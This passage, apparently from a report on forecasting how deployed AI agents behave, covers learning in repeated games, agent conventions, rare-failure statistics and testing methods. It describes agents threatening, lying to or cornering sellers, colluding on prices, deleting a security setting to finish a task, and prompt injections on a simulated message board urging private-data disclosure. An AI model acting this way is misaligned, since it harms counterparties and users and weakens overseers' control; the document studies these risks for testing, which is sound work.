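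Beliefs that meet the condition are harder to find, because a player's best strategy depends on its own beliefs, and the other player's beliefs have to allow for that strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which both players' beliefs meet it. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or until its opponent defects, and then defect for good. A player who expects defection from round 11 does best to start defecting in round 10. The opponent's beliefs allow for that plan, so both players have a grain of truth.

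These beliefs can be wrong even when they give accurate forecasts. Suppose one of these players meets a tit-for-tat player. Once the first player defects, it keeps defecting and tit-for-tat copies it, so the opponent behaves exactly as a player that never forgives would. The first player forecasts every later round correctly but never finds out that cooperating once would have led its opponent to cooperate again. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers forecasts of what will happen, but a tester often needs to know what would happen if the agent behaved differently.

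### Nachbar's conflict

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that players' beliefs about each other often cannot contain a grain of truth. In many repeated games, if players hold diverse enough beliefs and optimise against them, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

Matching pennies shows how the conflict arises. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match can learn to predict any strategy she considers possible, and her best strategy, s, involves no randomness. Suppose also that her opponent considers s possible. If her beliefs are as broad as his, she must consider it possible that he will work out what s would show next and show the opposite. Against that strategy, s loses every round. But she can learn to predict that strategy, so s should soon win nearly every round. This is a contradiction, so her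 opponent can't consider s possible.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended this to a larger class of games. In these games, the players' beliefs can't have all three of these properties: being diverse, letting the players learn to predict each other, and allowing for the players' own best replies.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that this requirement is too strong. Players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy they consider possible. With that weaker requirement, Bayesian players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games, including coordination games, in which everybody gains from making compatible choices. The result is more helpful for two agents that need to agree on a delivery date than for an agent that is deciding which deliveries to inspect.

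### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Nachbar's players have prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, let players turn past actions into forecasts by any rule they like. Their players, A and B, play matching pennies once a day for small prizes:

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
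| A shows heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A shows tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. If B seems to be alternating and A expects tails next, A will show tails for certain. If B is also a good forecaster, B will predict this and show heads, making A's forecast wrong. The same thing happens whenever a forecast makes either player certain what to do. For both forecasts to be right, at least one player must be about to choose at random, and the other must know the odds.

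A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same. Suppose A and B each show heads or tails. If the sides match, B has to buy a prize, which lowers B's satisfaction by 1 unit. If they differ, B gets chips, worth 1.2 units, for showing heads, or a coke, worth 1 unit, for showing tails. If B thinks A will show heads with probability p, showing heads is worth −p + 1.2(1 − p) to B, and showing tails is worth p − (1 − p). These are equal when p = 11/21, or about 0.524. B will therefore always show heads if its forecast is 0.52, and always show tails if its forecast is 0.53.

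B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the play so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts. B's taste for chips could be any real number in some range, so the probability that it makes B exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true in every round, so at least one player is always forecasting badly.

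So far, the players care only about the next round. Players who look ahead might use threats or take turns, which could make them predictable without any randomness. Foster and Young's proof for such players has three main steps:

1. Suppose that both players forecast well for a long stretch. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and either can roughly break even by tossing a coin each round. Neither can therefore expect to win much.
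2. If a player were nearly certain to show heads in some round, the opponent would foresee this and win the round. Since neither can expect to win much, both must be choosing at random, round after round.
3. A player who does this for many rounds must be indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. That is true for almost no set of tastes.

The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, each player randomizes among all its available actions. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. For almost all such payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that its average squared prediction error doesn't shrink to zero, and that the pair never settle near an equilibrium.

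### What the tester inherits

Foster and Young point out that an observer may still find regular patterns in the players' behavior. In fictitious play, a simple way to learn, each player forecasts that the opponent will show heads as often as in the past, then makes the best reply. When both players do this in matching pennies for equal stakes, each player's long-run share of heads approaches one half. Each player's forecast therefore approaches 50%, but it is off by about 50 percentage points in almost every round, because the opponent is certain to show one particular side. An observer who forecasts only the long-run share will be right.

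A tester may also know more than the players do. The theorem applies to players who see only each other's actions, but a tester with copies of both agents can run them together and watch. A forecast that is kept private also won't change what the players do. The tester faces the same difficulty as the agent mainly when the counterparty belongs to another firm, because both must then infer the counterparty's goals from its behavior.

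### Three ways out

Foster and Young's players are so exact that the slightest difference in value removes all randomness from their choices. Suppose instead that B shows heads with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ)),

where Δ is how much better heads is than tails, and τ sets how loosely B optimises. With τ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.02 leads B to show heads 55% of the time. B gives up an average of 0.009 units a round by sometimes choosing the worse side, but its behaviour now changes gradually with its forecast, so both players' forecasts can be right at once. Language-model agents are probably closer to this than to perfect optimisers.

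Even when good forecasts are possible, the players still need a way to find them. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, by Foster and Young, describes one. Each player adopts a hypothesis about the other's strategy, plays an almost-best reply to it, and frequently tests it against the other's recent actions. When a hypothesis fails, the player picks a new one. With suitable tests, such players spend most of their time near an equilibrium. However, they give up exact optimisation, and they never settle permanently, because a test will occasionally reject a correct hypothesis by chance. They may also have to try many hypotheses first, which could take too long for a purchasing agent that deals with a given seller only a few dozen times.

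The third way keeps exact optimisation but gives players a much stronger means of reasoning about each other. If A predicts B by running B's program, and B's program predicts A by running A's, neither run will finish. A perfect predictor of programs would also lead to a paradox, because a program could use it to look up its own output and then return something else. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an imaginary device that avoids both problems. A program can query the device about whether another program, with access to the same device, will output heads with probability greater than p. The device returns the correct answer if the probability is above or below p, but may return a random answer if the probability is exactly p. Now take a program that queries the device about whether it is itself more likely than not to output heads, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if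 the answer is no. If the device returns yes half the time, the program outputs heads half the time. The probability is then exactly 0.5, so the device is allowed to answer at random.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these devices to define a set of possible environments wide enough to include other Bayesian agents as powerful as the one doing the predicting. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they provide one. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies of agents whose beliefs cover the whole set. Each agent therefore gives some probability to the strategies the others use, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, two such agents that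 care mostly about the next round end up showing heads and tails about equally often.

Players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that anyone else is playing, can use Thompson sampling. They draw one possible environment at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were the real one, and then draw again. Over time, the probability that each player is making an almost-best reply approaches 1.

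This construction does not contradict the impossibility results, because it does not meet their assumptions. Nachbar's result requires that for every random strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action the random strategy might well have picked. Here, some random strategies have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's result requires payoffs that can be any real number. Wyeth and colleagues allow only a countable list of games, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

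The result requires all the players to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar. Copies of one language model might too, though nobody has shown this. A computer can only approximate the oracle with guesses that eventually converge, and nobody can tell at any point how close they are. The result shows that ideal reasoners can predict one another without contradiction, but it doesn't give testers a way to produce a forecast by a release date.

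### Two stable outcomes and a threshold

Even testers who know exactly how every agent chooses may predict the wrong outcome, because the same agents can settle into different patterns. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone.

Suppose agents on the parts market can pay by bank transfer or through an escrow service, which holds the money until the parts arrive. An agent that uses escrow saves $5 on a deal if the other side also uses it and nothing otherwise. An agent that insists on a bank transfer saves $3 whatever the other side wants. If everyone uses escrow, or everyone uses transfers, no agent gains by switching alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although escrow is better for everybody.

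An agent meets others at random, and a share x of them use escrow. The agent can expect to save 5x with escrow and 3 with a transfer, so escrow is better when x is above 0.6. Suppose that each month a fifth of the agents review their choice and pick whichever option is currently better. The table shows the share using escrow in two markets that start almost alike.

| Month | Start at 62% | Start at 58% |
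|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 58% |
| 1 | 70% | 46% |
| 3 | 81% | 30% |
| 6 | 90% | 15% |
| 12 | 97% | 4% |

The starting points that lead to an equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Here the basin for escrow is everything above 60%, and the basin for transfers is everything below. If testers survey 100 agents to estimate the starting share, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so they can't tell these two markets apart. They would need to survey about 2,400 agents to separate 62% from 60% by two standard errors. But if a market starts at 30%, a survey of 100 is enough to predict confidently that it will settle on transfers.

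A release can move a market across the threshold. Suppose 58% of agents use escrow, and a developer releases a new agent that uses it by default. If the new agent replaces transfer-using agents that made up 5% of the market, the share using escrow rises to 63%, and escrow takes over. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the timing, scale and interface of a deployment may decide which equilibrium a society gets. They add that habits and infrastructure may then make a bad equilibrium hard or impossible to leave. The colluding sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment may have been in an equilibrium of this kind. Trivedi and colleagues don't measure how often deployments move a system to another equilibrium, but the stag hunt shows that a small change can be enough if the system is already near a threshold.

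Random mistakes make the very long run easier to predict. In 1993, Peyton Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, showed that if players in a game like this occasionally choose at random, and such mistakes are rare enough, the population eventually spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium with the larger basin. On the parts market, that equilibrium would be bank transfers, even though everyone would save more with escrow. But many agents may have to make the same mistake at around the same time to move the market from one equilibrium to the other, and that could take longer than the firm stays in business.

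When a game has more equilibria, it may be even harder to predict which one the agents will reach. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* reports simulations of agents that learn to favour whichever option has paid better on average. In one game, two players each choose among four options and do best if they choose differently, which gives 12 equally good outcomes. Most pairs reached one of the 12, spread about evenly. Someone who knew the learning rule could therefore predict with some confidence that a pair would choose different options, but would have only about a 1 in 12 chance of predicting which ones.

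### Learning that never settles

Some learners don't reach an equilibrium. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players who repeat rock-paper-scissors and gradually shift towards the moves that have done well. If ties score zero for both players, their mixes of moves cycle regularly. If one player gains a little from a tie and the other loses the same amount, the mixes can become chaotic from some starting points, meaning that two almost identical starting points lead to paths that move apart exponentially.

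Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, even with a perfect model. Suppose the gap between two paths doubles every ten rounds. If a tester measures the starting mix to within 0.001, then after 100 rounds the error will be about as large as the whole range. Measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 33 rounds.

Tobias Galla and Farmer asked in 2013 how common this is. They randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and had the players use a standard learning rule from experimental economics. When players forgot old results quickly, they nearly always settled on a single outcome. When they had long memories and opposed interests, their play was often chaotic. With long memories and shared interests, there were many stable outcomes, and the starting point determined which one they reached. Farmer, Galla and James Sanders later found that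 chaos becomes more common as the number of players grows.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to language-model agents. An agent isn't learning in this sense if it keeps no memory between deals and its developer doesn't retrain it. Agents with long memories that compete with many others are closer to the chaotic case, but they don't update by a simple formula. Even in a chaotic system, long-run averages may be stable enough to forecast, just as climate can be forecast over periods too long for weather forecasts.

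### Conventions among language-model agents

Experiments with language models show more directly how a group selects an equilibrium. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of between 24 and 200 agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents drawn at random each chose a name from a shared list. They earned points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. The groups reliably settled on one name, even though each agent remembered only its own last few rounds and wasn't told about the wider group.

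Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested alone with an empty memory showed no preference between them. This bias can arise from how agents react to earlier results. Suppose agents' first choices are evenly split between Q and M, but after a failed match, an agent that chose Q sticks with it 60% of the time, while an agent that chose M sticks with it 50% of the time. Q would usually take over. Testers could discover this from a single agent by giving it invented memories and recording its next choice, but only if they thought to do so.

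The conventions were stable, but the whole group could switch to a different name when the researchers added enough agents that always used it. The number needed depended heavily on the model and on the names involved.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a larger experiment, by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, that removed the reward and the memory. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Every agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, each agent saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. Nobody asked the agents to agree, but most models tended to pick the more popular option, and small leads could grow until the whole group had made the same choice.

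All ten models followed the same mathematical law, with only one number differing between them. De Marzo and colleagues call this number the majority force, and the law also describes how atoms in a magnet line up. In the standard version of the magnet model, an agent that sees a share s of the group holding option A chooses A with probability

½ · [ 1 + tanh( β(2s − 1) ) ],

where β is the majority force and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If 60% of the group hold A and β is 2, the next agent chooses A with probability 0.69, so the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.8, the probability is 0.58, and the lead tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1.

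The researchers used the law to estimate how large a group could get before agreement became exponentially unlikely. The limit was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. These models are old, but the more capable ones generally agreed in larger groups, so current models may well agree in even larger ones.

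De Marzo warns that individually well-aligned agents could settle into a harmful pattern purely by conforming. The experiment can't show how likely this is, because neither option was right or wrong and nothing depended on the choice. An agent that follows the majority when choosing between two meaningless options might still resist if the majority were cheating customers.

A tester in this experiment could have learned a great deal about the group from one agent, although Öz writes that studying agents one at a time can't reveal what hundreds of them will do together. The tester would show the agent invented majorities of different sizes and record how often it went along with them. These records give β for the group size shown, and from β the tester can work out whether a group of copies will agree and roughly how long that will take.

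The tester still couldn't say in advance which option would win. From an even split, the two are equally likely to win, so no forecast can have an expected Brier score better than 0.25. But in a group of 100 with a β of 2, a standard approximation gives an option about an 84% chance of winning once 55 agents hold it, and about 98% once 60 do. A forecaster who watches the first few rounds can therefore usually name the winner. Somebody could also choose the winner by converting a few agents early on.

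## Behaviour that no test has shown

In the naming game, the agents chose from a fixed list, so a forecaster who picked the wrong winner still knew every possible outcome. Nobody has such a list for the parts market. Suppose that after its release, the purchasing agent does three things that it never did in its tests:

- It threatens a seller. Testers looked for threats in every run and found none.
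- It makes false claims to a seller who lied first, while working to a tight budget. The tests included lying sellers and tight budgets, but never both at once.
- It buys up a scarce part and resells it to rival buyers. None of the testers had thought of this.

Threats are a rare event of a known kind, so testers can use the number of clean runs to put an upper limit on their rate. The lying seller and the tight budget are a new combination of known elements, so testers need a rule for how their effects combine to make a forecast. Reselling is a new kind of strategy. Testers can't measure the rate of something they haven't imagined, but they can estimate how often new kinds of behaviour will turn up and sometimes work out from the agent's incentives which kinds to expect.

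### No failures in 3,000 runs

Suppose the agent threatens the seller with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of no threats in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see none can reject any value of p that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If an agent makes no threats in n independent test negotiations, the 95% upper bound on its rate of threats is about 3/n for large n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 negotiations without a threat, the bound is about 0.1%, which is compatible with 1,000 threats in a million negotiations. Testers would need 3 million negotiations without a threat to lower the bound to one in a million.

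Drug researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and calls its origin unknown. Regulatory guidance also uses the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, which can make them look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, but the true rate may be far lower. Testers who want more confidence can replace 0.05 with a smaller number in the general formula from *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. At 99% confidence, the bound after 3,000 clean runs is about 0.15%.

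The strength of a clean record also depends on how thoroughly the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a record to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the testers' software catches only half of all threats, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Dependence between runs can raise the bound even more. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 negotiations with each of 100 simulated sellers, and whether the agent makes threats depends entirely on the seller. The testers then have only 100 independent observations, and the bound is about 3%.

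### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats all clean runs alike, even if the agent came much closer to a threat in some than in others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. A query that elicits the behaviour once in 10,000 answers will look safe in almost any single test. Testers can still estimate its probability by sampling many answers, or calculate it directly if the behaviour is defined by the answer's exact wording.

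The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer, more dangerous queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p for the most dangerous query by the same factor. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is 2.

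| Number of queries | −ln p for the most dangerous query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |

A test of 1,000 queries, with one answer to each, would probably show no failures. But the line predicts that among 100,000 queries, at least one would cause a failure about one time in seven.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on several Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the misses must have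 been very large. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it gives a developer false reassurance.

The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a wide range of system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

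These deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. Somebody has to name a behaviour before measuring its probability, so the method could forecast threats but not reselling.

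### Familiar elements in a new combination

The purchasing agent's rate of false claims is 1% with honest sellers and 21% with sellers who lied first. If a tight budget raises the 1% to 4% and the two effects add up, the rate with both a lying seller and a tight budget should be 21 + 4 − 1 = 24%. But testers could equally well assume that the effects multiply the odds (the chance of a false claim divided by the chance of none). A lying seller multiplies the odds by about 26, which would raise the 4% to 52%.

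Both rules fit all three measurements. To choose between them, testers have to check each rule's forecasts against new combinations, as with the random groups of agents in an earlier section. Forecasts that still need checking are much better than none, because knowledge about the elements carries over to combinations that nobody has run.

Combining agents can also make a new action possible, such as when one agent can read records and another can send them out. A rule that only adjusts the rate of false claims can't predict such an action.

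### How often something new turns up

Testers can estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of behaviour without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their wartime work on codes, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose testers run 2,000 episodes, assign each to one kind of behaviour, and find 60 kinds that appeared exactly once. If they pick one of these episodes at random, there is a 60/2,000 chance, or 3%, that its kind of behaviour appears in none of the other 1,999. The next episode they run will be compared with 2,000 earlier episodes instead of 1,999, so its chance of showing a new kind is also about 3%.

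In general, the Good-Turing estimate is N₁/N, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once in N episodes. If kind k has probability pₖ, the expected value of N₁/N is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^(N−1),

and the expected chance that the next episode shows a new kind is

Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^N.

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − pₖ, which is close to 1 for the rare kinds that make up most of the sum.

The estimate depends on how testers sort behaviour into kinds. If they treat every transcript as its own kind, N₁ equals N and the next episode is certain to be new. If they put everything under "negotiates", no episode will be new. The 3% also includes harmless new behaviour, such as a new way to say thank you, and does not measure how much of the new behaviour will be dangerous.

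Copying can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the 2,000 episodes come from 100 groups of 20 agents, and an agent that finds a new trick immediately teaches it to its whole group. Each trick then appears at least 20 times, so N₁ and the estimate are both zero. If 40 of the groups each found a trick that no other group had, counting by group rather than by episode would give the next group about a 40% chance of showing something new.

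The estimate also assumes that the distribution stays fixed. If sellers learn to block the tricks they have seen, buying agents have more reason to try others, and new kinds of trick may turn up in more than 3% of episodes. The rule of three also fails under this kind of endogenous change, because a threat too rare to appear in 3,000 runs could become common if it worked once and other agents copied it.

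### New to whom?

Good and Turing's method assumes a fixed set of kinds, some of which nobody has seen yet, but a market might keep producing new kinds. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the sequence of items it produces is both novel and learnable. The items might be inventions, strategies or whole policies. The observer studies the items up to time t and predicts the item at a later time T, with error ℓ(t, T).

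The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet something later that is harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for any times t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that studying more of the sequence always improves the prediction.

Both conditions are necessary. Random static on a television is learnable, but once the observer knows the odds of each pattern, it gets no harder to predict. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels, the observer may keep seeing something new, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

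Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level, as open-ended for expert human players. As it trained, it kept finding strategies that surprised them, and they could improve by studying its play. Nothing it did would be new to an observer who already knew the perfect strategy, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. The definition also allows for time limits, as with AdA, an agent that kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

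If the parts market is open-ended for its testers, those who freeze their forecast at release will keep finding months that it predicts less accurately than earlier ones. Testers who keep watching the market will do better, because learnability means that its recent history helps them predict it. Whether the market is open-ended also depends on what they want to predict. A tester who cares only about average prices might find it quite regular, while one who tracks bargaining tactics sees new ones every month.

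No finite test can prove that a market will stay open-ended forever, and a long run of novelty doesn't mean that a system has tried everything. For example, researchers looking for weaknesses in copies of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, found winning strategies against them that were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

### Is every deployment unprecedented?

Trivedi and colleagues cite this work on open-endedness to argue that novelty limits prediction. They reason that deploying capable AI at scale creates strategic situations that have never existed before. Nobody can observe in advance what happens when a system operates among agents who know about it and adapt to it, so past data can help predict individual behaviour but not how the system will influence the world.

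Every negotiation is new in some respect, but most of the differences don't matter. Testers need to know whether a new situation differs from the tested ones in ways that change how the agents behave, and they can't tell this just from knowing that it is new.

New cases may also share mechanisms with old ones. An engineer can predict that a bridge of a new design will hold because steel behaves in it as it does in other bridges. Trivedi and colleagues imagine an evening in 2027 when rival AI booking systems reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use and the restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, which results in empty tables in restaurants that are officially full. This has not happened, but airlines have long overbooked flights because some passengers don't turn up. Someone who knew this could predict that restaurants would overbook, though not how many tables would stay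 empty. Trivedi and colleagues say that the kind of response to AI systems may be predictable even if the details are uncertain.

By the same reasoning, testers might well have foreseen reselling if they had listed the agent's permissions and asked what a greedy person would do with them. An agent that is rewarded for saving money and allowed to sell surplus stock has a reason to corner the supply of a scarce part, as traders have done for centuries.

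Reasoning from mechanisms works best where people understand the mechanism independently of the case they are predicting. Engineers can test steel on its own, but testers know a language-model agent mainly from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues showed that the same behaviour can fit many different internal models. Reasoning from mechanisms is therefore a good way to decide what to test next, but it seldom gives a reliable estimate of how often a behaviour will occur.

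### Terminal agents with broken assumptions

Testers can also find out how an agent behaves when its own expectations fail. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, did this in September 2026 with terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They built pairs of tasks with the same goal, one in the original environment and one in an environment that breaks something a successful approach relied on. An automated pipeline, with GPT-5.5 in all the model roles, built each pair as follows:

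1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. If it succeeds at least once, the pipeline lists what its attempts took for granted, such as permission to write in a certain folder.
2. The pipeline changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the grading stay the same.
3. It keeps the changed task only if the original reference solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts.
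4. It checks that the successful attempts really adapted to the change, and discards the task if any attempt tried to cheat the grader.

The change is there from the start, but nobody tells the agent, which usually finds out when a command fails or returns something odd.

The final set had 345 pairs from three collections of tasks. Seven models attempted each task five times. Their average failure rate rose from 16% to 47% on Endless Terminals, from 36% to 62% on TB-Lite, and from 44% to 60% on Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives each model's success rates on Endless Terminals, then the percentage of its original successes that it lost on each collection.

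| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Lost: Endless Terminals | Lost: TB-Lite | Lost: Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 23% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 34% | 39% | 39% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 19% | 30% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 63% | 67% | 53% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 51% | 66% | 59% |
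| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 63% | 68% | 67% |

Agents often noticed that something was wrong but did not work out what. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the problem in about 80% of attempts on Endless Terminals. GPT-5.5 found a working new approach in 77.5% of attempts, but Grok-4.20 did so in only 47.1%. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, the models recovered 72% of the lost performance on average.

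In one task, agents had to count error messages in log files that stored text in an unexpected format, so ordinary searches returned zero matches. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious and repeated the search, but then reported that there were no error messages. In one of its attempts, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw file, identified the format and got the counts right.

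These failure rates don't measure how often a random change to a computer would defeat an agent. The pipeline discarded changes that left the original solution working, which raises the rates, and changes that GPT-5.5 could never overcome, which lowers them. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks and was one of the models tested. Singh and colleagues warn that their use of language models to build and judge tasks may have introduced biases, and that the results don't establish how agents cope with several changes at once, with very long tasks or in open-ended deployment. The changes were mostly ordinary software features in unexpected places, so the study is better evidence of how agents handle new combinations of familiar features than of how they handle new kinds of event.

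### Coping as a disposition

How well an agent deals with a broken assumption might itself be a disposition that testers can measure and expect to carry over. The results across the three collections give this some support. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash never lost more than about 30% of their successes, GPT-5.4-mini always lost between 34% and 39%, and the other three models always lost more than half. General competence doesn't fully explain these differences, because in two of the collections GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but lost a larger share of its successes.

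However, one pipeline made all the changes, so the collections are less independent than they look. Training experiments suggest that the skill carries over only partly. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on terminal tasks, and its success rate on changed tasks from Endless Terminals was 11%. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed ones, the rate rose to 28% or 29%, depending on which tasks they replaced. On TB-Lite, which comes from a different source, the same replacement raised the success rate only from 2.7% to between 4% and 5%. The tasks also include nothing like a seller who changes tactics, because the computer doesn't respond strategically to the agent.

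Coping well can also mean doing something the owner would not want. In one of the tasks, a setting stopped the computer from looking for software packages to install, and the successful agent deleted the setting. This was correct because the task was to get installation working, but a firm might use the same setting on its own computers for security. An agent that treats every restriction as an obstacle would get full marks on a test that counts only completed tasks, so testers need to include some restrictions that the agent should respect.

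With those precautions, the share of new situations that an agent copes with in tests could help forecast its failures, even when nobody knows what the new situations will be. Suppose a firm estimates that 3% of negotiations will bring a new kind of situation, and its agent coped with 75% of the new kinds in its tests. The firm can then expect about 0.75% of negotiations to go wrong for this reason. This estimate holds only if the new situations in the tests are about as hard as those in the market, and a seller who profits from the agent's confusion will look for harder ones.

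## Simulated societies and live trials: how close they come to deployment

The closer a test comes to the market, the fewer differences there are to spoil a forecast. How far a result holds outside the test (its external validity) depends on the differences that remain. The agent may meet a different mix of situations on the market, or it may act differently in the same situation, for example because the firm has changed its tools or because it recognised the test. Write D_T and π_T for the mix and the policy in the tests, and D and π for those on the market. The error in a forecast rate of false claims is then

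r_test − r_market = Σₕ [D_T(h) − D(h)] · π_T(lie | h) + Σₕ D(h) · [π_T(lie | h) − π(lie | h)].

The purchasing agent's test rate of 3% combined a rate of 1% with honest sellers and 21% with the tenth of sellers who lied first. Suppose that half the sellers on the real market lie first, but a stricter instruction has cut the agent's rate with them from 21% to 5%. Its overall rate is again 3%. The forecast is right only because two changes cancel: the larger share of lying sellers adds 8 percentage points, and the stricter instruction removes 8. If the firm later removed the instruction, the rate would rise to 11%.

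The table lists the main ways to test an agent among others, with those closest to deployment at the bottom.

| Method | What testers control | What it leaves out | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted counterparties | Every message the agent receives | Replies that are not in the script | A rate for that script |
| Simulated population | The mix of agents and the rules, over many repeats | Real people and real stakes | A rate for the simulation, given enough runs |
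| Live laboratory | Who takes part and what the agent may do | Ordinary use | Usually only proof that something can happen |
| Limited field trial | Place, duration and spending limits | Responses that need time or scale | A rate for that place and period |
| Monitored release | The speed of release and what the firm records | What would have happened without the agent | An observed rate, once people are already exposed |

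### Scripts and planted temptations

Scripts make models easy to compare because each model sees the same messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes a browsing task in which the agent has no internet access but can use a simulated message board. Messages already on the board urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions.

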